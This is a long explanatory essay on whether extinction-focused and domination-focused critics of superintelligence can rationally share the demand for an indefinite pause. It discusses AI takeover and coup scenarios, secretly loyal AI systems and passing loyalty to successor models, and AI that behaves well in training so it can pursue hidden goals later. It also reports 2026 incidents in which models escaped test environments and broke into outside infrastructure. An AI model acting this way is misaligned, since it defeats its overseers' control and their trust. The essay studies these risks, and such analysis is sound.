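# An indefinite AI pause as common ground for people who fear extinction and people who fear domination

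## The two fears and what an indefinite pause would be

An indefinite pause on superintelligence is a proposed halt, with no end date, to the development of AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments would lift the halt only once certain conditions, called release conditions, were met. Many leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and people want to stop them for different reasons.

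Some people expect superintelligence to be misaligned. It would pursue goals that its makers did not intend and nobody could correct, and it would kill or disempower everyone. Others worry more about an aligned superintelligence, which would do what those who control it intend, whether or not this is good for anyone else. If a rival state, a company, a faction or a single leader controls it, everyone else may live under that ruler permanently. People who support a pause mainly because they fear misaligned AI make up the extinction camp, and people who support it mainly because they fear aligned AI in a rival's hands make up the domination camp. The domination camp can include people who fear each other's countries, such as an American who fears a Chinese superintelligence and a Chinese official who fears an American one.

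Whether the two groups can rationally agree on the same demand, and whether they would stick to it, depends on how each danger would come about.

### What solving alignment would settle

In AI research, "aligned" usually describes a relation between a system and whoever directs it, which is narrower than "good". *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals fit those of society at large, counting everyone the system affects. A system can be directly aligned without being socially aligned. The paper's example is a system that achieves the goal its operator assigned but polarises society in the process. The distinction also applies to models that companies train to refuse some requests, since a model that refuses a user because its developer wants it to is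 still carrying out the developer's intentions.

If engineers completely solved direct alignment, there would be no danger of a system acting on goals that nobody chose. Who gives the orders would still be an open question, and it would matter more because the system would reliably carry them out. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from this supposition and quotes a comparison by the researcher Tom Davidson. In a basic story of AI takeover, humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself. If a small group controls the AI instead, it seizes power for the group.

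### How a misaligned system could escape correction

Developers could build a misaligned system by accident, because the objective they train towards only approximates what they want, or because the system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. With current AI, people who notice the problem can retrain the system or switch it off.

The extinction camp argues that this remedy works only while people are more capable than the AI. A superintelligence with almost any goal that people would object to has a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. It could have this motive without hating anyone, since people would be in its way and using land and energy that it could put to other purposes. By assumption, it also plans, persuades and hacks better than they do. Persuasion's *We Need an International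 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that nuclear weapons remain tools in human hands, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives. The essay calls this the ultimate principal-agent problem, after the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a combination of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the infrastructure of three organisations, although a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access open. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that models' cheating on tasks may become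 harder to detect as the models become more capable. These findings from weaker systems make unintended behaviour in advanced ones plausible. They are much weaker evidence that people would be unable to correct it, since in both cases the companies found and investigated the breaches. The extinction argument depends on correction failing because of a gap in capability that does not exist yet.

### How an obedient system could make rule permanent

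The argument made by people who fear domination also has a gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so one must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Many companies and governments are powerful today, and courts, elections, strikes and rivals still constrain them.

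The fullest attempt at an explanation is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It begins with the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that can do the same jobs removes this dependence. Robots replace soldiers who might not shoot, software replaces civil servants who might stall, and a general strike loses its force when the economy runs without the strikers. After a successful coup, the ruler could even replace the allies who helped.

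Such loyalty could come about openly. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Or a chief executive who has already replaced staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors until it reaches the army. A handful of people might also keep the best systems to themselves. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, and Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times a human's hours, if such systems are by then as computationally efficient as the brain.

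Lock-in means that one party's power or values can no longer be dislodged, and a coup alone does not achieve it. Ordinary dictators die, lose wars or fall to rivals who catch up. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could deploy AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals long after the leaders die. Foreign rivals are harder to overcome, because a ruler would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

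*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a modest lead might grow into a decisive advantage. If two countries follow the same growth curve one year apart, and output doubles every four years, the leader's economy stays about 19 percent larger. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens even though the follower makes no mistake. The leader's economy is twice as large once output doubles annually, and sixteen times as large once it doubles every three months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the holder of a decisive advantage could use it to shut down all other AI programs by force, leaving no rival that could catch up.

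This last step looks like the least certain part of the argument. It holds only if growth accelerates for long enough and rivals neither steal the technology nor attack before the gap opens. *Extreme power concentration* points out that automation shifts power towards the owners of capital even without a runaway leader. That is true, but it implies only that power would become concentrated, not that it would stay that way. Forethought's researchers also consider domination a serious possibility but an avoidable one. They believe countermeasures such as audits for secret loyalties and military procurement from several suppliers could reduce the risk of coups to very low levels.

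Domination may nevertheless be the more lasting danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another, from state risks, which last as long as the condition does. Misaligned AI is mostly a transition risk. The risk may be very high at first, but it falls close to zero once developers know how to align a superintelligence and actually do so. Aligned AI creates a state risk. Even if its first controllers are benevolent and use it to cure disease, the danger remains, because power can corrupt them and they will have successors. Laws that reserve the system for elected leaders under strict rules offer limited protection. If a leader breaks the rules, the system won't resist, since by definition it tries to do what its operator wants, and the people who should enforce the rules then face a leader with a superintelligence.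 Several controllers might hold one another in check, but a covert AI attack is harder to identify as a clear violation than a nuclear strike, so deterrence among them could be shaky. An alternative is to build an AI that obeys no particular person and resists capture by anyone. That would require great confidence in the goals of a system that nobody commands, and the central objection of people who fear extinction is that nobody has grounds for such confidence.

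Many people hold both fears. US Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of a 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, warned of its use "by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The dangers can also occur in sequence, since a group might stage a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal and later lose power to them. A person's camp depends on which fear is behind their demand for a pause. People belong to the extinction camp if they would drop the demand on learning that alignment was solved, and to the domination camp if they would drop it on learning that their own side was certain to control the result. Some people would still want a pause in either case.

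### Three kinds of halt

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. The best-known proposal close to this type is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, though six months was a minimum rather than a fixed term. A date alone offers little to either camp. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI objects to the related idea of pacing AI development, because slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat at the end of it. The domination camp could add that the same rivals would resume their race when the pause ended.

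A permanent ban has no release conditions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose one in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The bill faced long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A British bill of the same month would also prohibit superintelligence, which it defines by a capability to neutralise or subvert human authorities. That definition covers a system that overthrows a government, whether on its own initiative or under orders.

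A later legislature can repeal any ban, even a "permanent" one. In practice, the three kinds of halt differ in which side has to make its case next. When a fixed term expires, those who want to keep the halt must get it renewed. Under an indefinite pause, those who want to build must show that the release conditions hold, and under a permanent ban they must get the law repealed.

An indefinite pause can also become a ban if nobody can meet its conditions. One commenter on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi about the 2025 statement, doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would have passed. The post also quotes a different objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball. He would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but he objected to "until proven safe" because it was unclear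 how existing research could continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI and had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

### Consensus and consent in the 2025 statement

The main example of a call for an indefinite pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and since signed by more than 71,000 people from an unusually wide political range. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble covers both fears, since its list of concerns includes human extinction, disempowerment, loss of freedom and civil liberties, and risks to national security.

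Headlines called it a ban, as in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. But the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition of scientific consensus but omits the condition of public support. Under the statement, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be off limits if the public did not want it.

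The extinction camp needs scientific consensus. If experts broadly agreed that people could keep control of a superintelligence, and were right, the danger of misalignment would be largely gone. That consensus would reassure the domination camp much less, because a system under one ruler's perfect control is controllable. How much the condition covers depends heavily on what "safely" means. In a comment that Hardin (2026) collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for systems incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". On that reading, the condition also covers some abuse by controllers. But whether a given government would abuse a superintelligence is a political judgment, and computer scientists have no special competence to make it.

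Public buy-in therefore has to address most of the domination camp's concern, and it does address some of it. A company or junta that solved alignment in private could not claim to have met the statement's terms, and people outside the laboratories would gain a veto.

The trouble is that buy-in is a property of a public as a whole, and domination is something one part of the world does to another. Imagine a country in which 70 percent of voters trust the government that would control the superintelligence, and 30 percent belong to groups that this government has promised to put in their place. Buy-in is strong, and the 30 percent have exactly as much to fear as before. The same goes for foreigners. The statement does not specify whose public counts or how much support is enough, and the poll that the institute released alongside it covered only Americans, 64 percent of whom thought that superintelligence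 should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control. Elected governments can certainly favour what others dread: in September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." (Trump was proposing at the time to rename all AI "super intelligence", so this is poor evidence of a considered policy on the real thing.)

In ordinary politics, a minority accepts losing a vote partly because there will be another one. But if control of a superintelligence leads to lock-in, the majority cannot later withdraw its consent, and people who voted yes could end up ruled by a successor they would never have chosen. Even if elections continue, consent can lose its meaning. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought whose views Qureshi reports, thinks a small elite with vast AI workforces could get around the existing checks on power and make elections irrelevant.

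Developers could also set out to create buy-in. Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so that people would let the company build it. It isn't sinister for a company to make its case, but *Extreme power concentration* cites a UK government study which found that AI models already persuade people in ordinary chats better than expert canvassers do. Those with the most to gain from public approval would have the best models.

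The declaration described in The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Bengio and other signatories of the 2025 statement also signed, keeps the pause and both conditions for ending it. It adds a separate principle against concentrated power and "societal lock-in", but does not make that principle a condition for ending the pause. A government could therefore meet both conditions, lift the prohibition, and still be the ruler that the domination camp feared.

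## Whether rule by someone else's AI can be as bad as extinction

The strength of the domination camp's case depends on how bad life under a rival's aligned AI would be. If it would give everyone a good life, only the extinction camp has a serious reason to stop superintelligence. But if its rule would be about as bad as extinction, a danger as grave as extinction would remain even after alignment was solved.

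People could lose their lives and welfare, their standing as free persons, and the future they value. Their standing as free persons is their ability to refuse, to object and to have some say over those in charge. The future they value includes the fate of their culture and descendants and, for some, what humanity eventually does with the rest of the universe. A misaligned AI that kills everyone takes all of this, and a cruel human ruler could too. A benevolent ruler threatens only people's standing and the future they value. The ruler's subjects might live long and comfortably, but only for as long as the ruler wanted, and in a world arranged to the ruler's taste. Two people who agree about what such a ruler would do can therefore still disagree about how bad it would be.

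On a rough scale for comparing the answers, a misaligned AI has value 0, one's own side's aligned AI has value 1, and a rival's aligned AI has value r. If r is close to 1, it hardly matters which side wins. A rival's AI is as bad as a misaligned one if r is 0, and worse if r is negative. People have defended positions along the whole scale.

### Abundance under a single ruler

Some people in the extinction camp put r close to 1. They think almost everything about the future depends on whether engineers learn to build an aligned superintelligence before someone builds a misaligned one. If the engineers succeed, on this view, everyone gets a utopia, and who builds the superintelligence affects only the details.

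The main argument that rule by someone else's AI would be less bad than extinction is economic. A superintelligence could produce so much that keeping everyone rich would cost its controller almost nothing, so even a ruler who cared only slightly about strangers might do it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues on these grounds that most people might be fine even under an extreme dictatorship.

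Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* gives the most detailed defence of rule by one person with an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd argues that rulers have been cruel mostly because they were greedy, frightened or badly informed. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Some Russian nobles exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced ruin themselves. A Soviet official promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need anyone's rubber or labour, would not fear rebellion, and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd expects this security to make most people kinder over time. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance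 of a horrible one at 1 to 10 percent, though he calls these guesses unreliable.

Herd is right that no past ruler had this kind of power, but that also makes Herd's optimism hard to support. A ruler who needs nothing from people has no reason to exploit them, but also no practical reason to keep them alive. *AI centralization and the One Ring* instead argues that most people behave decently because they have broadly similar amounts of power, and because they influence and depend on one another. If so, absolute power would remove the cause of the decency Herd is counting on. Herd's optimism also depends on the ruler wanting honest advice. Herd thinks few rulers would order their AI to flatter them, because they would remember having done it, but plenty of rulers have knowingly preferred flatterers.

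Herd's figures are compatible with a fairly low r, because the horrible outcomes could be far worse than extinction. If there were a 95 percent chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 5 percent chance of one worth minus 10, the average would be about 0.36. Abundance also mostly protects welfare. Herd lists forced adulation, the erasure of cultures and an end to moral progress among the things that could go wrong, and a ruler could impose all of them on rich, healthy people.

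### How different other people's values are

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that would put r near 0. It begins with a claim about misaligned AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest proponents of the extinction argument. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so a superintelligence pursuing something slightly different would produce a future worth almost nothing.

The argument is roughly that two goals can lead to the same actions in everyday life, where options are limited. A superintelligence would search a much larger set of options and choose the most extreme, so the same two goals may lead it to unrelated actions. For example, an AI that valued pleasant experiences but had no notion of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever.

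This argument applies to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe of wonderful experiences inside simulations, which Yudkowsky would regard as a near-total loss. Many people also care mostly about themselves, their families and their communities, so their goals already conflict.

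Carlsmith thinks nobody has properly defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. But he still thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. Taken to its limit, the fragility argument implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and even their own future self after reading a persuasive book, which is a good reason to suspect that the argument overstates how much small differences matter.

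The argument is also a problem for the domination camp, because hardly anyone in it would personally control their own side's AI. If values are so fragile that a Chinese leader's future is worth nothing to an American voter, an American president's future is probably worth very little to that voter too. The benchmark of 1 therefore falls along with r. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the ideal number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ about as much as randomly chosen people do. A single ruler from either side is far below that range.

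Differences in values are a better argument against concentrated power than against a particular rival having it. Carlsmith reaches a similar view. People with very different values now live together tolerably well, partly because none of them has enough power to impose their ideal world on the rest.

### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

A human ruler could also be worse than a misaligned AI. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note. He begins by observing that AI systems at the time were more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Developers reward AI for behaving well, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people.

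But the relevant comparison is between the people who would seize power and the AIs that would, because the average person and the average AI wouldn't take over the world. If an AI takes over, its alignment training has failed in at least one important respect. Nobody knows much about the values of future AIs, so those values could vary widely, and the worst could be very bad. Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse, but only moderately, because he thinks seizing power mainly shows that an agent won't accept correction or respect rules. Its other goals could still be fairly humane.

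A human takeover would also be evidence about the ruler's character, because people who would seize the world are unusually likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to make people suffer for its own sake. Davidson adds that an AI able to take over would probably be too competent to make certain disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats, although a person who followed AI advice could avoid them too. He does see one reason a human ruler might behave better after taking over, which is that people often behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler who already has everything has less need to.

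LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* mostly attacked the claim about AI values. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because doing so would let it pursue them later, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what those goals are. Davidson himself warns that future systems will do more of their training on automated tasks, such as programming, that reward productivity rather than kindness. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 strengthen this worry.

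Another objection is that an AI takeover is more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone. Most of what people want, including love, status and even being feared, involves other people, so few rulers would want to be alone. One commenter answered that a Hitler who needed no allies and could replace people with AI companions might kill more than 95 percent of humanity. That is possible, but the survivors would have some chance of recovery, which extinction rules out.

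Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that takes over may have mostly decent values, and a human usurper could well be worse. If it is hard, the AI's goals are probably unrelated to anything people care about. Davidson could be right without human rule being as bad as extinction, because part of his case is that an AI takeover might leave much of value. His argument about character applies most strongly to people who stage coups. A foreign government that builds superintelligence first has not shown the same willingness to seize the world, so r could reasonably be higher for a rival democracy than for a junta.

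### Red or dead

The lowest estimates of r come from people who think some kinds of rule would be worse than death. *Alignment to Evil* warns that an authoritarian could capture a project that had solved alignment and use it to create a dystopia. It mentions a finding that a tenth of people say they want to create a hell with eternal suffering. Answers about a hypothetical hell are weak evidence of what people would do, but one person in charge who meant it would be enough to create one. In that case r would be negative, and progress on alignment would make matters worse.

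Most of the domination camp fears something milder than hell. People publicly debated a comparable choice during the Cold War. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan notes that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters tended to fear the Soviets more. Each group stressed its own fear and played down the other's.

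The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of accepting domination if survival required it. *Christianity Today*, which strongly disapproved, cited a 1958 report in *Time* that Russell thought nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, and that he preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war. *The Quick and the Dead* described his campaign as choosing life even if it meant surrender.

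Sidney Hook, an American philosopher who debated Russell in The New Leader, called this position "criminal folly" in *The Cold War and the West* (1962). For Hook, the freedom to say no to tyranny was at stake. That freedom is close to what standing as a free person means here. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) quotes his remark that it is better to be a live jackal than a dead lion, but only for jackals.

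Hook also made an early version of the lock-in argument. He wrote that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face destruction. People would then comply for the same reason they had disarmed. Surrender might not even bring safety, since the Communist powers could later fight each other and leave the West "both Red and Dead".

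But Hook thought it absurd to treat war and surrender as the only options. He believed that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to defend itself, and that the balance of terror could last until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. His argument therefore supports taking some risk of extinction for the sake of freedom, but he did not make the much stronger claim that extinction was better than Soviet rule.

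McMahan thought nuclear war was clearly worse than Soviet rule. He argued that anyone who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose death, whereas a war would kill people who preferred to live. Soviet rule would also affect who met whom and when they had children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. If those people's lives were worth living, Soviet rule would not have made them worse off, and from an impersonal point of view it would be better for them to exist than not. He added that Soviet rule could not be expected to last forever.

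These arguments are weaker when the ruler has a superintelligence. A sufficiently cruel ruler might use it to prevent people from choosing death. A ruler with obedient machines would also lack the Soviet leaders' practical reason to keep a large population alive. *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI could make states more stable and totalitarian than any before, which would undermine McMahan's assumption that bad rule eventually ends. For someone who cares mainly about lives and welfare, rule would still have to be very bad to be as bad as extinction. Permanent rule could come much closer to being that bad for someone who cares mostly about freedom or the long-term future.

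### Accepting one disaster to avoid the other

The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes and criticises, for choosing between options that each risk a disaster. It applies when people can rank the outcomes and their probabilities but have no reliable numbers. Under the principle, they should choose the option that makes a disaster of either kind least likely. Kavka used it to defend nuclear deterrence because he thought deterrence carried a smaller risk of the greater disaster than disarmament did of the lesser one.

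Kavka's principle leaves out how much worse one disaster is than the other. To take invented numbers, suppose that keeping nuclear weapons brings a 5 percent chance of nuclear war and a 1 percent chance of Soviet rule, and that giving them up brings a 1 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of Soviet rule. The principle favours keeping the weapons, because the total risk is 6 percent with them and 11 percent without them. If war counts as a loss of 1 and Soviet rule as a loss of 1 − r, the expected losses are 0.05 + 0.01(1 − r) with the weapons and 0.01 + 0.10(1 − r) without them. These are equal when 1 − r is about 0.44, so with these odds, anyone who thinks Soviet rule is less than 44 percent as bad as nuclear war should prefer to disarm.

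McMahan objects that Kavka had not shown that deterrence had the lower total risk. It isn't enough for war under deterrence to be less likely than Soviet rule under disarmament. In the example, if deterrence also brought an 8 percent chance of Soviet rule, its total risk would rise to 13 percent and the principle would favour disarmament. McMahan instead proposes reducing the chance of the worse disaster, as long as this does not raise the chance of the lesser one by a significantly larger amount.

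Kavka's principle could be useful to the two camps because it doesn't require them to agree on which disaster is worse, and a pause might reduce the risk of both. But they would need to agree roughly on the probabilities and regard both outcomes as disasters. A person who puts r at 0.9 would not regard a rival's rule as a disaster in the same sense, and might even welcome it.

One reply to Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups makes this point. If a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would prevent the AI takeover by ending the race, it is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10 percent. If an AI takeover counts as a loss of 1 and has a 30 percent chance of happening, continuing the race has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the coup.

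The calculation assumes that a coup would end the danger. But a coup in one country would not end the international race unless that country was far enough ahead to stop everyone else. A misaligned AI might also keep a human leader as a figurehead until it no longer needed one.

It also assumes that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as to replace a good future. But if the AI seizes a country and hands power to the person who gave the order, alignment was probably going well. If the chance of AI takeover in such a world was only 5 percent, the coup causes a loss of 0.1 and avoids an expected loss of 0.05. The AI's obedience isn't conclusive evidence, since a society careless enough to permit a coup may have been careless about alignment too.

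An attempt to seize power with AI could also fail by letting a misaligned AI take power for itself. Plotters would have to train an AI to conceal its loyalties and pass audits, get it into the military without proper safeguards, and follow plans they might not fully understand, all of which would help a misaligned AI take over. If 40 percent of attempts ended that way and the rest succeeded, the expected loss from an attempt would be 0.46, worse than the 0.3 from doing nothing.

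Finally, the right figure depends on who is using it. A tenth may be about right for someone who cares mainly about welfare and expects a tolerant ruler, but it is far too low for someone the ruler wants dead. It is probably also far too low for someone who thinks a comfortable life at another person's mercy has lost most of its value.

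## The argument that both camps should prefer a pause

People can disagree about how bad a rival's rule would be, and about how likely it is, and still want the same policy. Unlike Kavka's principle, the usual argument for a joint pause lets each camp use its own probabilities. It has four premises:

1. Each camp's best outcome is out of reach or too risky to pursue. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and few people can expect any say over the one that gets built.
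2. Without a pause, each camp's worst outcome is quite likely.
3. Ordinary life without superintelligence is tolerable to both camps.
4. Governments could actually bring about a pause, and it would hold off both dangers while it lasted.

If all four are true, a pause is the best option that either camp has, though it is neither camp's ideal.

### Distrust as a reason for a ban

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, gave a version of this argument in reply to the view that an aligned superintelligence would bring everyone a utopia, whoever built it. Ruthenis agreed that hardly anyone wants humanity to die, but thought that the utopias of most people, companies and governments would mean death or a hellscape for most others, and that this was as true of an American company as of the Chinese government. Ruthenis thought that even a democratic vote on the AI's values would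 not help, because all the widely used methods of collecting and combining people's preferences were terrible. Ruthenis would trust a few specific people with the job, but saw no reason the people of Indonesia should trust them.

Ruthenis thinks the obvious response to distrust, building superintelligence before anyone else does, is self-defeating. Rivals who distrust each other will race, nobody can solve alignment during a race, and so everyone dies, including the winner. But the rivals can agree on a ban. Ruthenis would combine it with slower routes to greater intelligence, such as enhancing human brains with biotechnology. People could then bargain over their differences as they went along, and no one would decide the whole future in a single moment.

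The argument gives the domination camp a reason to care about misalignment, since a race would not get them the obedient AI they want. Its weakest step is the claim that racing makes alignment practically impossible. Racing does leave less time for checking, but someone who expects companies to solve alignment anyway, because customers want AI that does as it is told, could accept everything Ruthenis says about distrust and still decide to race. The slower routes could also lead to domination if only a few people had access to enhancement.

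### Many problems and one remedy

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (Dickens, 2026) starts from the dangers that would remain after engineers had solved alignment, including coups, misuse, mass unemployment, the mistreatment of animals and of AIs themselves, and a gradual loss of human influence as machines take over more of the work. Even one unsolved problem could make the future catastrophically bad, so solving any single one achieves little. If there were five problems, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about a third. A pause would give people more time to work on every problem at once, including alignment.

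Dickens argues against building an aligned superintelligence first and relying on it to solve the remaining problems. If the AI's values are fixed, people have to get them right beforehand. If the AI is corrigible, meaning that it follows its controllers' orders and lets them change its goals, whoever gets access first could use it to take over the world.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* called this a false dichotomy. Developers could aim for an AI that refuses to help with power grabs but accepts changes to its values when many parties approve them through a legitimate process. Dickens answers that such an AI would still have some values that nobody could ever change, and that nobody knows how to specify "don't help with power grabs" well enough to make it permanent. That seems right given current knowledge, but the dilemma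 then describes only the present state of research, and researchers could use a pause to work out how to build the kind of AI the commenter describes. The commenter also supported a pause or a large slowdown.

Another reply accepted that these dangers were real but treated them as a political problem. On this view, an AI that fully shares someone's values will do whatever that person would want on reflection, so all that matters is whose values it has when it starts. Dickens conceded that a good person with absolute power would solve every problem on the list. But he thinks good people have practically no chance of winning a struggle for that power, because power-hungry people would win it. If he is right, almost everyone should expect to lose, including many people who now think of the leading company or government as their own.

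In a companion essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens compares the case for pausing because of these problems with the case for pausing because of alignment. The post-alignment case is stronger in that AI companies are working on alignment but mostly ignoring the other problems, and weaker in that people might not use a pause to solve them. Most people care little about the welfare of AIs or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might do better on such matters than people would. This weakness matters less for domination, which people do care about, although those with the most power to prevent it may also gain the most from it.

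### How long the problems would take

Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography before turning to the philosophy of AI, sees unsolved philosophical problems as another reason to pause. Dai thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one danger besides misalignment will probably remain unacceptably large. Knowing whether AIs can suffer may require understanding consciousness. Advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good remedy exists. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and comparable fields have made slow progress.

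AI could speed up this work, but Dai doubts that it would do so reliably. Developers can train a model on mathematics or programming because they can check the answers. Nobody has a comparable check for philosophy, so a model might learn to produce persuasive arguments instead of correct ones. Dai describes a philosophical dispute as a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially. AIs could extend the tree much faster than people can read it, and people would be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions too.

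The main objection is that the returns to delay probably diminish quickly. If the benefits grow with the logarithm of the time available, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai answers that this may hold for one problem but not for several that all need solving. In Dai's example, the chance of having solved a problem after x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). This chance starts at 50 percent and rises to 75 percent after ten years and 87.5 percent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four independent problems of this kind, the chance of having solved them all rises from 6 percent to 32 percent in the first decade and to 59 percent in the second, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

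The example supports a long pause only if failure on any one problem ruins everything. If solving three of the four problems is nearly as good as solving all of them, short pauses again offer the best return. The domination camp may be in this position, since it has one main problem and might accept a shorter pause that produced workable safeguards against a takeover.

### Why so few of the people who should agree do

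A commenter on Dickens's essay was confused that so few people both discuss problems beyond alignment and support a pause. Dickens had similarly noticed that research agendas on these problems usually don't mention a pause at all. Dai has asked why philosophers who put the risk from AI at around 10 percent don't treat the difficulty of the philosophy as a reason to stop.

If the argument is sound, people who have studied AI-enabled coups and concentrated power should be among the keenest supporters of a pause. Many of them aren't, which is awkward for the argument. Some may simply consider a pause unattainable and prefer to work on something else. Others trust specific safeguards, such as the audits and military procurement that Forethought's researchers favor. One person who replied to Dickens was worried about concentrated power and wanted to prepare for a pause, but thought it should come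 when AI could greatly speed up work on the problems. They also stressed that the pause itself must not concentrate power.

People can hold any of these positions and still accept the first three premises. They either reject the fourth or compare a pause with something better than an unrestrained race. So the puzzle doesn't show that the two camps want different things, though it suggests that the argument is less obvious to well-informed people than it looks when written in four lines. The evidence is also thin, since it consists of the impressions of a few people in a small community.

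### A test with numbers

Each camp's choice can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence is misaligned, and q the chance that one's own side controls it if it is aligned. As before, a misaligned AI is worth 0, one's own aligned AI is worth 1, and a rival's aligned AI is worth r. Let v be the value of a pause, including whatever may follow it.

Development then leads to one's own aligned AI with probability (1 − p)q and to a rival's with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Multiplying each probability by the value of the outcome and adding the results gives the expected value of development, and a person should prefer a pause when v is higher:

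v > (1 − p)[q + (1 − q)r]

Suppose that v is 0.6 for everyone. A typical member of the extinction camp might think that misalignment is as likely as not, and that a rival's AI would be nearly as good as their own side's. A typical member of the domination camp might expect alignment to go well but think a rival would win, with bad results.

| | Extinction camp | Domination camp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment, p | 0.5 | 0.1 |
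| Chance that one's own side controls an aligned AI, q | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of a rival's aligned AI, r | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected value of development | 0.475 | 0.324 |
| Value of a pause, v | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss from misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss from a rival's control | 0.025 | 0.576 |

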